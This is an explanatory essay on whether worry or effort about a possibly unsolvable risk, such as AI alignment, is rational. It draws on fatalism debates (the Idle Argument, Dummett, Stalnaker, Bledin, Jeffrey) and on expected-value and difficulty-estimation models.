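# Is it rational to worry about a risk that may not be solvable?

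## The argument that worrying is pointless either way

A familiar piece of advice holds that worrying is never worthwhile. If people can solve a problem, they have no need to worry about it, and if they cannot, worrying will not help them. Ancient Greek philosophers debated a close relative of this argument, the Idle Argument, and the Indian Buddhist monk Shantideva put the advice into a verse in the eighth century. People now also apply it to dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, funders and researchers must decide how much to spend on such dangers, and an argument that settled the question without any evidence about the danger would save them a great deal of work.

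In steps, the argument runs:

1. Either people can solve the problem or they cannot.
2. If they can solve it, worry is unnecessary.
3. If they cannot solve it, worry is useless.
4. So worry is pointless, whichever is the case.

Logicians call this form a dilemma, and it is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1 to 3 has to accept step 4. Step 1 looks safe because it says only that either a claim or its denial is true. The argument therefore depends on steps 2 and 3, and on what "worry" and "can solve" mean in them. Part of its appeal is that it needs no facts about the risk, such as its probability, cost or deadline, so a person can apply it as easily to a lost suitcase as to an approaching asteroid.

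### Worry, concern and expected value

In everyday speech, "worry" covers both a feeling and a policy. It is better to use "worry" for distress about a possible harm and "concern" for treating a risk as a reason to spend attention, money or effort on it. A pilot who works through the checklist before every flight shows concern about engine failure but may feel no distress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, describe in MIRI's *What does it do to your daily life* how believing that the danger from AI is extreme changed their priorities. Soares left the tech industry in 2014 for a third of his former salary, because the problem seemed important and few other people were working on it. The decision would have been the same whether he made it in dread or in good spirits.

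Some people explicitly recommend concern without worry. In an online forum discussion, *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk?*, one contributor argues that alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, is probably intractable in theory. The contributor takes this as a reason not to worry, but not to stop working on the problem, since people can still reduce a risk they cannot remove.

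The largest risks, called existential risks, are those of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one as long as the survivors could rebuild.

Economists and decision theorists commonly compare actions with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town faces a 10% chance of a flood that would do £50 million of damage. A barrier would cost £1 million, and engineers give it an even chance of holding. Without the barrier, the expected loss is £5 million. With it, the expected loss is £2.5 million plus the £1 million for construction, so building saves the town an expected £1.5 million. The council can therefore decide to build without knowing whether the barrier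 would stop the flood, and worry plays no part in the calculation.

### Three versions with three conclusions

The boldest version of the argument divides the cases by whether the disaster will happen. If it will, precautions are useless, and if it will not, they are unnecessary, so nobody should bother with them. In an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, a civilian reasons this way and stays out of the air-raid shelter. This version applies to action as well as worry, so it implies that people should give up shelters and vaccines along with their fear.

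The four steps above divide the cases by solvability instead. That leaves more room for action, because a solvable problem is one that somebody's action would end. The conclusion depends on what "worry" means. If it means the feeling, the conclusion is that people should stay calm. If it means concern, step 2 becomes the claim that a solvable problem needs no extra effort, step 3 that effort on an unsolvable problem is wasted, and the conclusion that nobody should devote anything more to the problem. This stronger conclusion needs stronger premises. In particular, step 2 now requires that somebody *will* solve the problem without the extra effort, but "can solve" means only that somebody *could*.

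A more modest version of the argument applies only to distress, not to the duty to act. In *A Special Message from His Holiness the Dalai Lama*, dated 30 March 2020, the Dalai Lama (2020) mentioned both the Covid-19 pandemic and extreme climate change, acknowledged that anxiety and fear are natural, and passed on what he called wise advice. If there is something to do, people should "do it, without any need to worry"; if there is nothing, further worry will not help. He also called for action in the same message, praising governments for their efforts against the virus and urging people to use science "with determination and courage".

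A writer can easily slide from dismissing distress to dismissing concern without noticing. Two weeks later, in the *Time* article *Prayer Is Not Enough*, the Dalai Lama (2020) again told readers to work on any problem that has a solution, but he wrote of a problem without one that "we need not waste time thinking about it". This wording dismisses attention as well as distress, and attention is part of concern. The rest of the article calls for action against the virus, so he can hardly have meant to discourage research. Still, a doctor who believed a disease was incurable and followed the April wording would stop thinking about it, and would then be unlikely to discover that the belief was wrong. Under the March advice, the same doctor could calmly keep looking for a cure.

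Morris reports in *A Message of Hope From the Dalai Lama* that a journalist asked the Dalai Lama in September how people who were struggling should cope. The Dalai Lama answered that they should "make effort to overcome" a problem they can overcome, and that "too much worry" is no use when they cannot.

### The argument in debates about AI

Writers on AI risk have compiled lists of the objections they meet, and both halves of the solvability version appear in these lists, though usually as separate objections. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts the objections into six categories. "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" includes the view that the problem is trivial and that ordinary AI research will solve it as a by-product. This is step 2, though about concern rather than worry. "AI Can't be Safe" includes step 3, the view that research on controlling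 AI is wasted effort because some publications show that parts of the problem are impossible to solve.

Yampolskiy answers the optimists with cybersecurity, a problem that nobody ever completely solves even with significant effort. The comparison is evidence against expecting an automatic solution, but a pessimist could cite it too, since it also shows that effort can fall short of a complete solution. He replies to the pessimists that whether the control problem is solvable is still an open question, and that "not trying is the first step towards failure". He also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who uses the word "deflection" for accepting that a problem is real and then arguing against any attempt to solve it, sometimes on the ground that it is unsolvable.

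Another answer in *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk?* combines the two halves. Its contributor, who does not endorse the argument, suggests that AI safety may be "either easy, or almost impossible to solve", in which case people might do better to work on something else, such as global coordination. Unlike "solvable or unsolvable" in the four steps, "easy or almost impossible" does not cover every case, and somebody would have to investigate whether problems of this kind rarely fall in between. The conclusion is also milder than that of the four steps, because it redirects effort instead of ending it.

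In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell judged the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be "neither minimal nor insuperable".

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title as the 2021 catalogue, quotes a writer who uses a similar dilemma to reach the opposite advice. The writer argues that if the dangers are as easy to avert as some optimists think, people lose very little by starting early, and if averting them is difficult but doable, people lose much by starting late. This argument leaves out a case too, in which nothing would work. People would then lose whatever they had put into the attempt, and the argument gives no indication of how much that might be.

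It is hard to tell how often anyone seriously makes the whole either-way argument about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophy paper from January 2025, reconstructs three common objections: that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, that the real problem is human frailty, and that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene. The either-way argument is not among them, although the checkpoint objection comes close to step 2. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark described the response to the prospect of uncontrolled superintelligence as denial, mockery and resignation. Resignation is roughly how someone who accepts step 3 would feel. This evidence suggests that people mostly encounter the argument in parts. Someone who hears "it will sort itself out" from one expert and "nothing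 will help" from another can put the two together, even if nobody has defended the whole argument.

### What "solvable" means

Suppose a tenant discovers a roof leak on Monday, and heavy rain is forecast for Thursday. The problem is solvable in principle, since roofers routinely fix such leaks. It is solvable in time only if a roofer can finish the repair before Thursday. Even if a roofer is available, the tenant may not be able to solve it, because only the landlord may order work on the roof and the landlord is not answering the phone. So a roofer can be right that the leak is easy to fix while the tenant is right that they cannot get it fixed before the rain.

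People who discuss AI move between the same three senses. The impossibility results behind "AI Can't be Safe" are about what anyone could do in principle. The computer scientist Michael Littman called the serious study of safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with a human's breadth of ability, "futile" without an understanding of AGI. In the 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he compared it to engineering airbags before anybody had thought of cars. His objection was instead about what researchers could usefully do at the time, and such objections weaken as researchers learn more about the systems.

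Whether a risk can be solved in time depends on when the harm will occur and when people could have a solution ready, and both dates are unknown. A distant harm can therefore call for concern today. Russell gives the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He argues that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

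All three senses appear in a single entry of *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, which lists positions that would each remove the need to worry about superintelligence. Its "Solvabilists" believe that people can solve the danger in time to put the solution into practice. One form of the position also requires believing that whoever leads the race to build such a system will have time to apply the solution without losing the lead. This last condition has little to do with whether a technical solution exists, since a laboratory could have the right method and skip it because a competitor was three months behind.

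For a decision, the useful meaning of "solvable" combines the three. A problem is solvable if the people in question can solve it before the harm arrives, with resources they have or could get. Those resources include other people's help, so a tenant who can reach the landlord through a neighbour has more of them than one who cannot. Whether a problem is solvable also depends on how it is described. Nobody can stop Thursday's rain, but if the problem is that the furniture will get wet, the tenant can solve it by moving the furniture.

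### The questions a decision-maker has to answer

Someone who must decide about a particular risk needs answers to questions that the four steps pass over:

1. Does the outcome depend on what people do now, or would it be the same whatever they did?
2. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, how likely are people to succeed, and how much would a little more effort raise that chance?
3. Would the same money and labour achieve more on a different problem, one that already receives more funding, or less?
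4. For advanced AI, where researchers disagree about whether a solution exists at all, what does the evidence support?
5. Which possibilities should people plan for, and what should make them change course?
6. How much should a society give up when human survival is at stake?
7. How much distress, if any, helps people to do all this well?

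## Why the argument fails, and what is left of it

The oldest version of the argument divides the cases by whether the disaster will happen, and it is the version philosophers have studied most closely. The version about solvability has a different fault, which is easier to see once the older version's fault is clear.

### The Idle Argument

The Greeks called the older version the Idle Argument because, as Buller explains in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995), anyone it persuaded might sink into inaction. The Roman statesman Cicero recorded it in 44 BCE in a treatise on fate, in a passage that *The Lazy Argument* gives in Latin and English. It concerns a patient who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

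1. If the patient is fated to recover, the patient will recover with or without a doctor.
2. If the patient is fated not to recover, the patient will not recover, with or without a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus (third century BCE) believed that fate settles everything, so he could not deny step 3. According to Cicero's *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942), he separated simple events from complex ones. Socrates' death is a simple event. If he is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. The birth of Laius's son Oedipus is a complex event. If Laius is fated to have this son, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Similarly, if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he needs an opponent. Chrysippus called such things "co-fated", meaning that fate includes both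 the outcome and the acts that bring it about. A patient may be fated to call a doctor and to recover as a result, and for that patient step 1 is false.

His reply also works for people who do not believe in fate. In the course notes *Fatalism*, Uzquiano distinguishes changing the future from affecting it. Nobody can change the future, in the sense of making something that will happen not happen, but people affect it whenever their acts help to cause what happens. Suppose it is already true in June that a writer will finish a book by September. That may be true only because the writer will set aside time for it. According to Uzquiano, the fatalist starts from the claim that the future is fixed and wrongly concludes that acts have no influence on it.

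### Dummett's air raid

The argument was popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War, when people said that a bomb either "had my number on it" or did not. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, imagined a civilian who hears the siren and sets off for the shelter, and a fatalist who tries to stop her. He broke the fatalist's reasoning into small steps:

1. Either she will die in the raid or she will survive it.
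2. If she is going to die, she will die even if she takes precautions.
3. If she is going to survive, she will survive even if she takes no precautions.
4. So if she is going to die, her precautions will be ineffective.
5. And if she is going to survive, her precautions will be superfluous.
6. Either way, precautions are pointless.

Some philosophers reject step 1 because they deny that statements about an undecided future are true or false yet. Dummett thought this didn't help much, because the fatalist can start instead from the claim that "she will die in the raid" either will become true or will become false.

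Dummett was willing to accept steps 2 and 3 as well. Both have the form "if *p*, then if *q* then *p*", which is correct on many readings of "if", including the material conditional of elementary logic. On that reading, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever B is true, whatever A is. He also called step 4 indisputable, so his objection is to step 5.

Suppose the civilian will go to the shelter and survive, and a bomb will flatten her house. Since she will take precautions, the condition "if she takes no precautions" is false. On the weak reading, any sentence that begins with that condition is therefore true, including both "if she takes no precautions, she will survive" and "if she takes no precautions, she will die". Dummett counts her precautions as capable of being effective if it is true both that she will survive if she takes them and that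 she will die if she doesn't. Both conditionals are true here, so he accepts the fatalist's claim that "if she takes no precautions, she will survive", but denies that it shows her precautions to be ineffective. The fatalist could insist on a stronger "if", on which the two sentences about neglecting precautions cannot both be true. But then the fact that she will survive no longer implies that she would survive without precautions, so step 3 is unsupported.

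This is enough to refute the fatalist, but the civilian still doesn't know how useful the shelter is. On the weak reading, anyone who shelters and survives meets Dummett's condition, even on a night when no bombs fall. To decide whether to go, she needs to know how often the shelter saves someone who would otherwise have died.

### Later diagnoses

Robert Stalnaker thought Dummett was roughly right but had not explained why the argument sounds so convincing. In *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), he argued that people who find it convincing are not confusing two senses of "if", and that both halves of the argument are good reasoning of a certain kind. If the civilian, while still undecided about the shelter, had somehow learned either that she would die or that she would survive, she could reasonably have concluded that going there was pointless.

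Stalnaker thinks the fatalist goes wrong in the last step, when combining the two halves of the argument. An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is reasonable, in his sense, if anyone in a position to accept the premises is also in a position to accept the conclusion. A reasoner may conclude "C or D" from "A or B" if C follows validly from A and D follows validly from B. This rule does not extend to inferences that are reasonable but not valid. Each half of the fatalist's argument is reasonable for someone who knows how the night will end, but the civilian does not know that.

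In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Justin Bledin, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, gives a version of the argument about what is better for the person in danger. The fatalist tells someone at supper that they are better off staying put whether they are going to die or survive, since if they are going to die, going to the shelter would only spoil the meal. Bledin supposes that a large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely. A large bomb kills the person anywhere, and a small one kills them only if they stay at the table. Survival is worth 100 units, death is worth −100, and going to the shelter subtracts 1.

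| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 | 32.3 |
| Stay at the table | −100 | −100 | 100 | −33.3 |

Staying is better by one unit whether the person dies (−100 against −101) or survives (100 against 99). Yet going to the shelter is better overall by about 66 units, because it cuts the chance of death from two thirds to one third.

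Bledin allows the fatalist to say "whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying" if this means only that staying is better supposing you will die, and also better supposing you will not. The fatalist still cannot conclude "you are better off staying", because which act is better depends on what the person knows.

He gives a parallel case. Rose has two orange cats and one grey, and Pearl has two grey and one orange. One of the six is missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. If the missing cat is Rose's, it is more likely to be orange, and if it is Pearl's, it is more likely to be grey. So whoever owns it, the two colours are not equally likely. But someone who does not know the owner should think them equally likely, since three of the six cats are orange and three are grey.

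Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, is less generous to the fatalist in Dummett's example. He doubts that "if I survive, precautions are pointless" is true even on its own, since a survivor would normally think there was some chance that the shelter had saved them. He also takes arguments of this kind as a challenge to modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "if A, then B" and "A", while Bledin defends the rule. These disagreements don't change the advice to the civilian, since all four philosophers reject the fatalist's conclusion. In Bledin's table, taking shelter is the better option only because of the small bomb.

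### When dominance reasoning works

The fatalist misuses dominance reasoning, a respectable method in which we choose an act because it does at least as well as the alternatives in every possible state, and better in some. If one umbrella is cheaper than another and works just as well in rain and in wind, the buyer can choose it without a weather forecast. In the same way, staying at the table seems better than going to the shelter, whether the person is going to die or survive.

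The *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) describes a military version, credited to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. If an army is going to win a battle, a small force is better because the victory is more glorious. If it is going to lose, a small force is better because fewer soldiers die. The commander concludes that it is better to attack with a small force. But the commander has compared small and large forces only when the outcome is the same, and the actual choice may be between winning with a large force and losing with a small one.

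Richard Jeffrey discussed the problem in the section "Dominance, and a Fallacy" of *The Logic of Decision*. His example, which *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) recounts from the second edition, is nuclear disarmament. An advocate might argue that a country is better off disarmed whether war comes or peace lasts, so it should disarm. The argument leaves out deterrence, since disarming may make war more likely. Jeffrey's remedy is to add the premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed".

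An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether disarming changes the chance of war. Suppose war is worth −100 to an armed country and −80 to a disarmed one, and peace is worth 0 to an armed country and 10 to a disarmed one. Disarming is then better whether or not war occurs. If the chance of war is 10% either way, disarming has an expected value of 1 and staying armed has one of −10. But if disarming raises the chance of war to 30%, its expected value falls to −17, and staying armed is better. Jeffrey noted that an advocate of disarmament can still rescue the conclusion by arguing that weapons deter some wars but cause others by accident, so that the two effects cancel out. The argument would then depend on the evidence for that factual claim.

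Smoking shows that the same preferences can lead to different decisions, depending on how the act and the state are connected. Charlow writes that before he quit, he enjoyed smoking and so preferred it to abstaining, whether or not he was going to get cancer. He was still right to quit, because smoking causes cancer. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey considers the statistician R. A. Fisher's 1959 hypothesis that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In Jeffrey's illustration, people with the bad form of the gene have a 20% chance of cancer and people with the good form have a 1% chance, whether they smoke or not. A smoker who does not know which form they have would put their chance of cancer at 9.3% if they continue and 2.5% if they quit, but only because quitting is a sign of having the good form. If that hypothesis were true, quitting would not lower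 a smoker's risk of cancer, and a smoker who knew which form they had would do better to carry on.

### A solvable problem can go unsolved

Solvability is more like Fisher's gene than like war, because it usually does not depend on whether people decide to act. Whether engineers can hold up an unstable hillside depends on the rock and on the materials and time they have, not on whether they decide to try. An argument that divides the cases by solvability can therefore usually satisfy Jeffrey's extra premise, which the Idle Argument cannot. The main exception is an act that postpones the harm, because a problem that people cannot solve in one year may be solvable in ten.

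The argument fails because a solvable problem may still go unsolved without extra effort. Dominance reasoning works only if making no extra effort does at least as well as making it whenever the problem is solvable. That is true of a roof leak that the landlord is about to fix anyway, but not of one that will continue until the tenant acts.

Someone defending the argument could redefine "solvable" to mean that somebody will solve the problem whatever the decision-makers do, and "unsolvable" to mean that nobody will, whatever they do. Both premises about concern then become much more plausible, but it may no longer be true that every problem is either solvable or unsolvable, because some problems may be solved only with extra effort. The *'Idle Argument' Essay* finds the same flaw in the battle argument. A small force is better if victory or defeat is guaranteed whatever the size of the force,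 but the army might need a large force to win. Each argument needs one meaning to make its list of cases complete and another to make its premises true.

A defender might also say that solvable problems generally find solvers, especially when the stakes are high. This is often true, but it depends on what other people do, so it becomes less reliable as more of them adopt the argument. When a water main bursts in a busy street, a resident can assume that somebody has called the water company. If every resident assumes this because the leak is fixable, nobody reports it.

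### Three cases instead of two

A useful table therefore needs a third row, as Bledin's needed the small bomb. Call it the effort-dependent case: the problem is solved if the extra effort is made and not otherwise. Suppose a town lies below a hillside that may slide and destroy it. A regional agency is already draining the slope, and the council is considering whether to pay for extra drains. Geologists offer these probabilities:

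| Case | Probability | Without the extra drains | With the extra drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved anyway: the agency's work is enough | 50% | Town survives | Town survives |
| Effort-dependent: the slope holds only with the extra drains | 10% | Town destroyed | Town survives |
| Unsolvable: the slope will slide regardless | 40% | Town destroyed | Town destroyed |
| **Chance that the town survives** | | **50%** | **60%** |

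These rows describe how the slope would behave under each choice, so the choice does not alter their probabilities. Jeffrey's premise holds, but neither choice dominates the other, because the council does better by keeping its money in the first and third rows and far better by spending it in the second.

If the slide would destroy £200 million of property, the expected loss is £100 million without the extra drains and £80 million with them. The drains are therefore worth buying if they cost less than £20 million, a tenth of the £200 million at stake. In general, if *p* is the probability of the effort-dependent case, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the effort, the effort is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

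The other two probabilities do not appear in that formula. If the geologists instead put "solved anyway" at 5% and "unsolvable" at 85%, the town would be in much greater danger, but the extra drains would still be worth up to £20 million. People who argue over whether a problem is probably easy or probably hopeless may therefore be arguing about something that doesn't affect this decision, which depends on how much probability they leave in between.

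The table also shows that step 2 gets the effect of good news backwards. Suppose a new survey rules out the third row, so the council learns that the problem is solvable. The effort-dependent case now has 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or about 17%, so the extra drains are worth up to £33 million instead of £20 million. Although the town is safer than the council had thought, the council has more reason to buy them.

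In nine cases out of ten, the drains will make no difference, because the slope would have held without them or will slide in spite of them. A resident who looks back will probably be able to say, correctly, that the money was unnecessary or useless. This may explain some of the argument's appeal, since its two cases cover most of what happens. But fire insurance also goes unused in most years, and homeowners do not conclude that they should cancel it.

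The three rows simplify the choice in two ways. First, a much larger scheme might hold the slope even if the proposed drains could not. For the decision about the drains, this case belongs in the third row, because the town is lost whether or not they are built. A council considering the larger scheme would have to move the case to the second row.

Second, effort can backfire. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the agency's work would have been enough on its own but digging the extra drains will loosen the rock and bring the hillside down. The town's chance of surviving with the extra drains then falls from 60% to 57%, and they are worth buying only if they cost less than 7% of the loss, or £14 million. If the chance of doing damage were greater than 10%, the council should refuse even free drains.

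### When nobody can fix the harm

The third row is a weaker case for inaction than it seems. "Unsolvable" there means that nobody can stop the hillside from sliding, but people can sometimes still reduce the harm. The town's residents could move to the other side of the valley before the slide, and they would lose their buildings but survive. Likewise, people who cannot deflect an asteroid may be able to leave the area where it will land, and people who do not know how to make a dangerous technology safe can decline to build it.

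People can also limit a harm that they cannot prevent. Builders, for example, can make houses that withstand earthquakes. In the town, sirens and a cleared evacuation route would reduce the loss from a slide. If they saved a quarter of the loss in the unsolvable case, which has a 40% chance, the expected saving would be 10% of the total loss. That is as much as the drains would save, and the council could do both. The expected loss would then fall from £100 million to £60 million, plus the cost of the two measures. Without the drains, the preparations would save more, because the slope would also slide in the effort-dependent case, and they would save a quarter of the loss in half of all cases.

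Delay can be valuable even when the harm eventually comes. Pumping water out of the hillside might delay the slide by ten years. The residents would have ten more years in their homes, and the children who grew up there in that time would not think the pumping had been wasted. Delay also gives engineers longer to find a method that works. If they find one in the ninth year, the problem was solvable after all, because the resources people had included a way to delay the slide.

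For these reasons, the inference "if they cannot solve it, concern is useless" is invalid. The forum contributor who considered alignment probably intractable, and still wanted people to work on reducing the risk, was being consistent. To show that concern is useless, one must also rule out avoiding, delaying and limiting the harm. Each of these is a separate factual question, and each option has its own drawbacks.

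These responses can compete with attempts at a solution. A council with £15 million may not be able to afford both drains and sirens, and a town that relocates needs neither. The three-case table can include such options if each gets its own column and the council compares expected losses, but the answer then depends on more estimates than the single figure of 10%.

### Where effort really is wasted

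Part of the old argument is still correct. Extra effort is wasted if there is a negligible chance that it will decide whether the problem is solved, and nobody can usefully avoid, delay or limit the harm. This is true whether the problem would probably be solved anyway or is probably unsolvable.

Some dangers seem to meet both conditions. Physicists have speculated that the vacuum of space could collapse into a more stable state, starting at one point and spreading outwards at close to the speed of light. The collapse would arrive with almost no warning, and nobody could outrun it or take shelter from it by any known means. As far as anyone can tell, a government would achieve nothing by preparing for it. At the other extreme, a resident who has seen the repair crew arrive at a burst water main has no reason to phone the water company again.

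Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the size of the loss and the cost of acting. If the geologists gave the effort-dependent case a probability of one in ten thousand, the drains would be worth at most £20,000 to the town. That would not pay for any drains, but it might pay for a geologist to spend a few weeks checking the estimate. A much larger loss would justify spending more at the same probability.

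So the advice to do nothing can be right about a particular danger, but only someone who knows a good deal about that danger can responsibly give it. Most of all, they need to estimate how likely it is that the outcome depends on effort. Geologists can estimate this for a slope from boreholes and the record of similar slopes, but it is much harder to estimate for a problem that nobody has solved before.

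## Estimating the chance of success when the difficulty is unknown

People working on a problem that needs solving only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving a famous conjecture, may not know whether it will take a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand. In a 2014 series of essays published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple way to estimate their chance of success.

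### A threshold at an unknown height

In his model, a problem's difficulty *D* is the total resources needed to solve it. People solve the whole problem once they have spent *D*, and their work achieves nothing before then. If they knew *D*, they could compare it with their budget. Since they don't, they have to assign probabilities to its possible values.

The model is meant for problems where people do not know even the order of magnitude of *D*. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that they should be no more than 30% confident that *D* lies within any given tenfold range. Their probability distribution would then be a wide, smooth hump when plotted on a scale where each step multiplies the difficulty by ten. He replaces it with a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on that scale and runs from *x*, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to *y*, the most that could plausibly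 be needed. Each doubling of difficulty between *x* and *y* then has the same probability.

Suppose that *x* is 100 person-years, a person-year being one person's work for a year, and that *y* is 1,000,000. The box then covers four tenfold steps, and each step has a probability of 25%, which passes the test. Spending 10,000 person-years covers two of the four steps, so it has a 50% chance of success. In general, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is the share of the box that they have covered:

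chance of success by *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Now suppose that researchers have spent the 10,000 person-years without success, and would have recognised a solution if they had found one. They now know that *D* is more than 10,000, so they can discard the half of the box below 10,000 and spread all their belief over the other half, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Doubling the total to 20,000 person-years covers log 2 / log 100 of that range, so it has a 15% chance of success.

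The same reasoning gives the marginal chance of success, which is how much one more unit of resources raises the probability of a solution. At *z*, one extra unit moves the researchers along the logarithmic scale by about 1/*z*, because that is the slope of the natural logarithm. The distance left to the end of the box is ln *y* − ln *z*. Dividing one by the other gives:

marginal chance after spending *z* without success = 1 / (*z*(ln *y* − ln *z*))

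After 10,000 person-years of work, one more person-year has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of solving the problem, so a team of 20 people working for five years would have about a 0.2% chance. After only 1,000 person-years, the chance per additional person-year is about 1 in 6,900. Early work is much more likely to succeed in this model, which is why neglectedness matters when people compare problems.

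### When there may be no solution

The box contains all the probability, so anyone who uses it alone assumes that some amount of work between *x* and *y* would succeed. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible. To allow for this, people also need to estimate the probability that a solution exists.

Suppose someone believes, before any work begins, that a problem has an 80% chance of being solvable. Out of 100 problems like this one, 80 would have a solution and 20 would not. The first 10,000 person-years would solve half of the 80, leaving 40 solvable problems and 20 unsolvable ones. The chance that a still-unsolved problem has a solution therefore falls from 80% to 67% (40 in 60). Doubling the effort would solve 15% of the 40 solvable problems, which is 6 of the remaining 60, so it has a 10% chance of success.

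If *p* is the initial belief that a solution exists and *F* is the chance that the work so far would have found it, the belief after failure is:

*p*(1 − *F*) / (*p*(1 − *F*) + 1 − *p*)

The 10% is the probability of the effort-dependent case, provided nobody else would supply the extra 10,000 person-years. There is a 57% chance that a solution exists but needs more work than that, and a 33% chance that no solution exists.

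The chance that the problem is solvable in time may be lower than the chance that a solution exists. If people could put in only 100,000 person-years in total before the harm arrived, they would succeed only if *D* was below that. Those values of *D* cover half of the remaining box, so the chance that the problem is solvable in time is half of 67%, or 33%.

The table shows what happens to the same estimates as the researchers go on spending without success.

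| Person-years spent so far | Belief that a solution exists | Chance that doubling the effort succeeds | Chance from one more person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 6% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 7.5% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 10% | 1 in 69,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 15% | 1 in 460,000 |

A thousandfold increase in failed effort lowers the belief in a solution only from 80% to 50%. The chance that doubling the effort will succeed rises, because each doubling covers a larger share of what is left of the box. But a doubling takes 100 person-years in the first row and 100,000 in the last, and the chance that a single person-year will succeed falls about 400-fold. The rise also depends on keeping *y* fixed, and researchers who had spent 100,000 person-years in vain might reasonably decide that they had set it too low.

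The 80% has to be what people believed, or would have believed, before the first 10,000 person-years of work. Otherwise, the estimate counts the same failure twice. Someone who already knows about the failed work and still thinks there is an 80% chance that a solution exists should not lower that figure again. For that person, doubling the effort has a 12% chance of success.

### Which guesses matter

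The model's three starting figures are all guesses, and some affect the answer more than others. Each row of the next table changes one figure and keeps the rest of the example the same, with 10,000 person-years already spent.

| Change | Belief that a solution exists, after the failure | Chance that doubling succeeds if one exists | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 15% | 10% |
| Initial belief 95% | 90% | 15% | 14% |
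| Initial belief 50% | 33% | 15% | 5% |
| Initial belief 20% | 11% | 15% | 1.7% |
| *y* = 100,000 | 57% | 30% | 17% |
| *y* = 100 million | 73% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| *x* = 1 | 57% | 15% | 8.6% |
| *x* = 1,000 | 73% | 15% | 11% |

The lower bound hardly matters, because it affects only how strongly the past failure counts as evidence that no solution exists. It has no effect for someone who is sure that a solution exists.

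The upper bound matters more. If two people both start with an 80% belief that a solution exists, but one puts the upper bound at 100,000 person-years and the other at 100 million, their estimates of the chance that the next 10,000 person-years will produce a solution differ by only a factor of three, even though their upper bounds differ by a factor of a thousand. Because the model uses the logarithm of difficulty, bad guesses about difficulty have a limited effect on its estimates.

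The estimate is more sensitive to the initial belief that a solution exists. Lowering that belief from 80% to 50% halves the estimate, about as much as raising the ceiling a hundredfold does. Lowering it to 20% cuts the estimate to a sixth. To show that more effort is nearly worthless, a pessimist therefore has to be confident that there is no solution, not just that one is probably very hard to find.

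### The Pareto version

Someone who knows almost nothing about a problem may be unable to name a floor or a ceiling. Cotton-Barratt discusses an alternative for this case, which Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had proposed for the time until researchers have a clear path to AGI. If people have no idea of the scale of *D*, their belief should have the same shape whether they measure effort in hours or in centuries. Only a power law has this property. After they have spent *z* without success, their belief about *D* becomes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that *D* exceeds some larger amount *Z* is (*z*/*Z*)^α. The number α controls how much probability goes to enormous difficulties, with more going to them when α is small. The marginal chance of success is:

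α / *z*

This has the same 1/*z* factor as the box version, with α in place of 1/(ln *y* − ln *z*). In the example, the two marginal chances agree if α is about 0.22. They diverge as work continues, because each doubling of the work has the same chance of success under the Pareto version, while under the box version that chance grows as the work approaches the ceiling.

The choice of α makes a large difference, and pure ignorance seems to imply a value of 1. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events that have never happened, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* trials without a success is 1/(*n* + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 when a decade is one trial, but 11/21 when each year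 is a trial. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 1/2. They recommend using this limit, so that after a time *T* without success, the chance of no success in a further time *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). Applied to effort instead of time, this is the Pareto version with α = 1, in which doubling the effort has a 50% chance of success, compared with 15% in the box.

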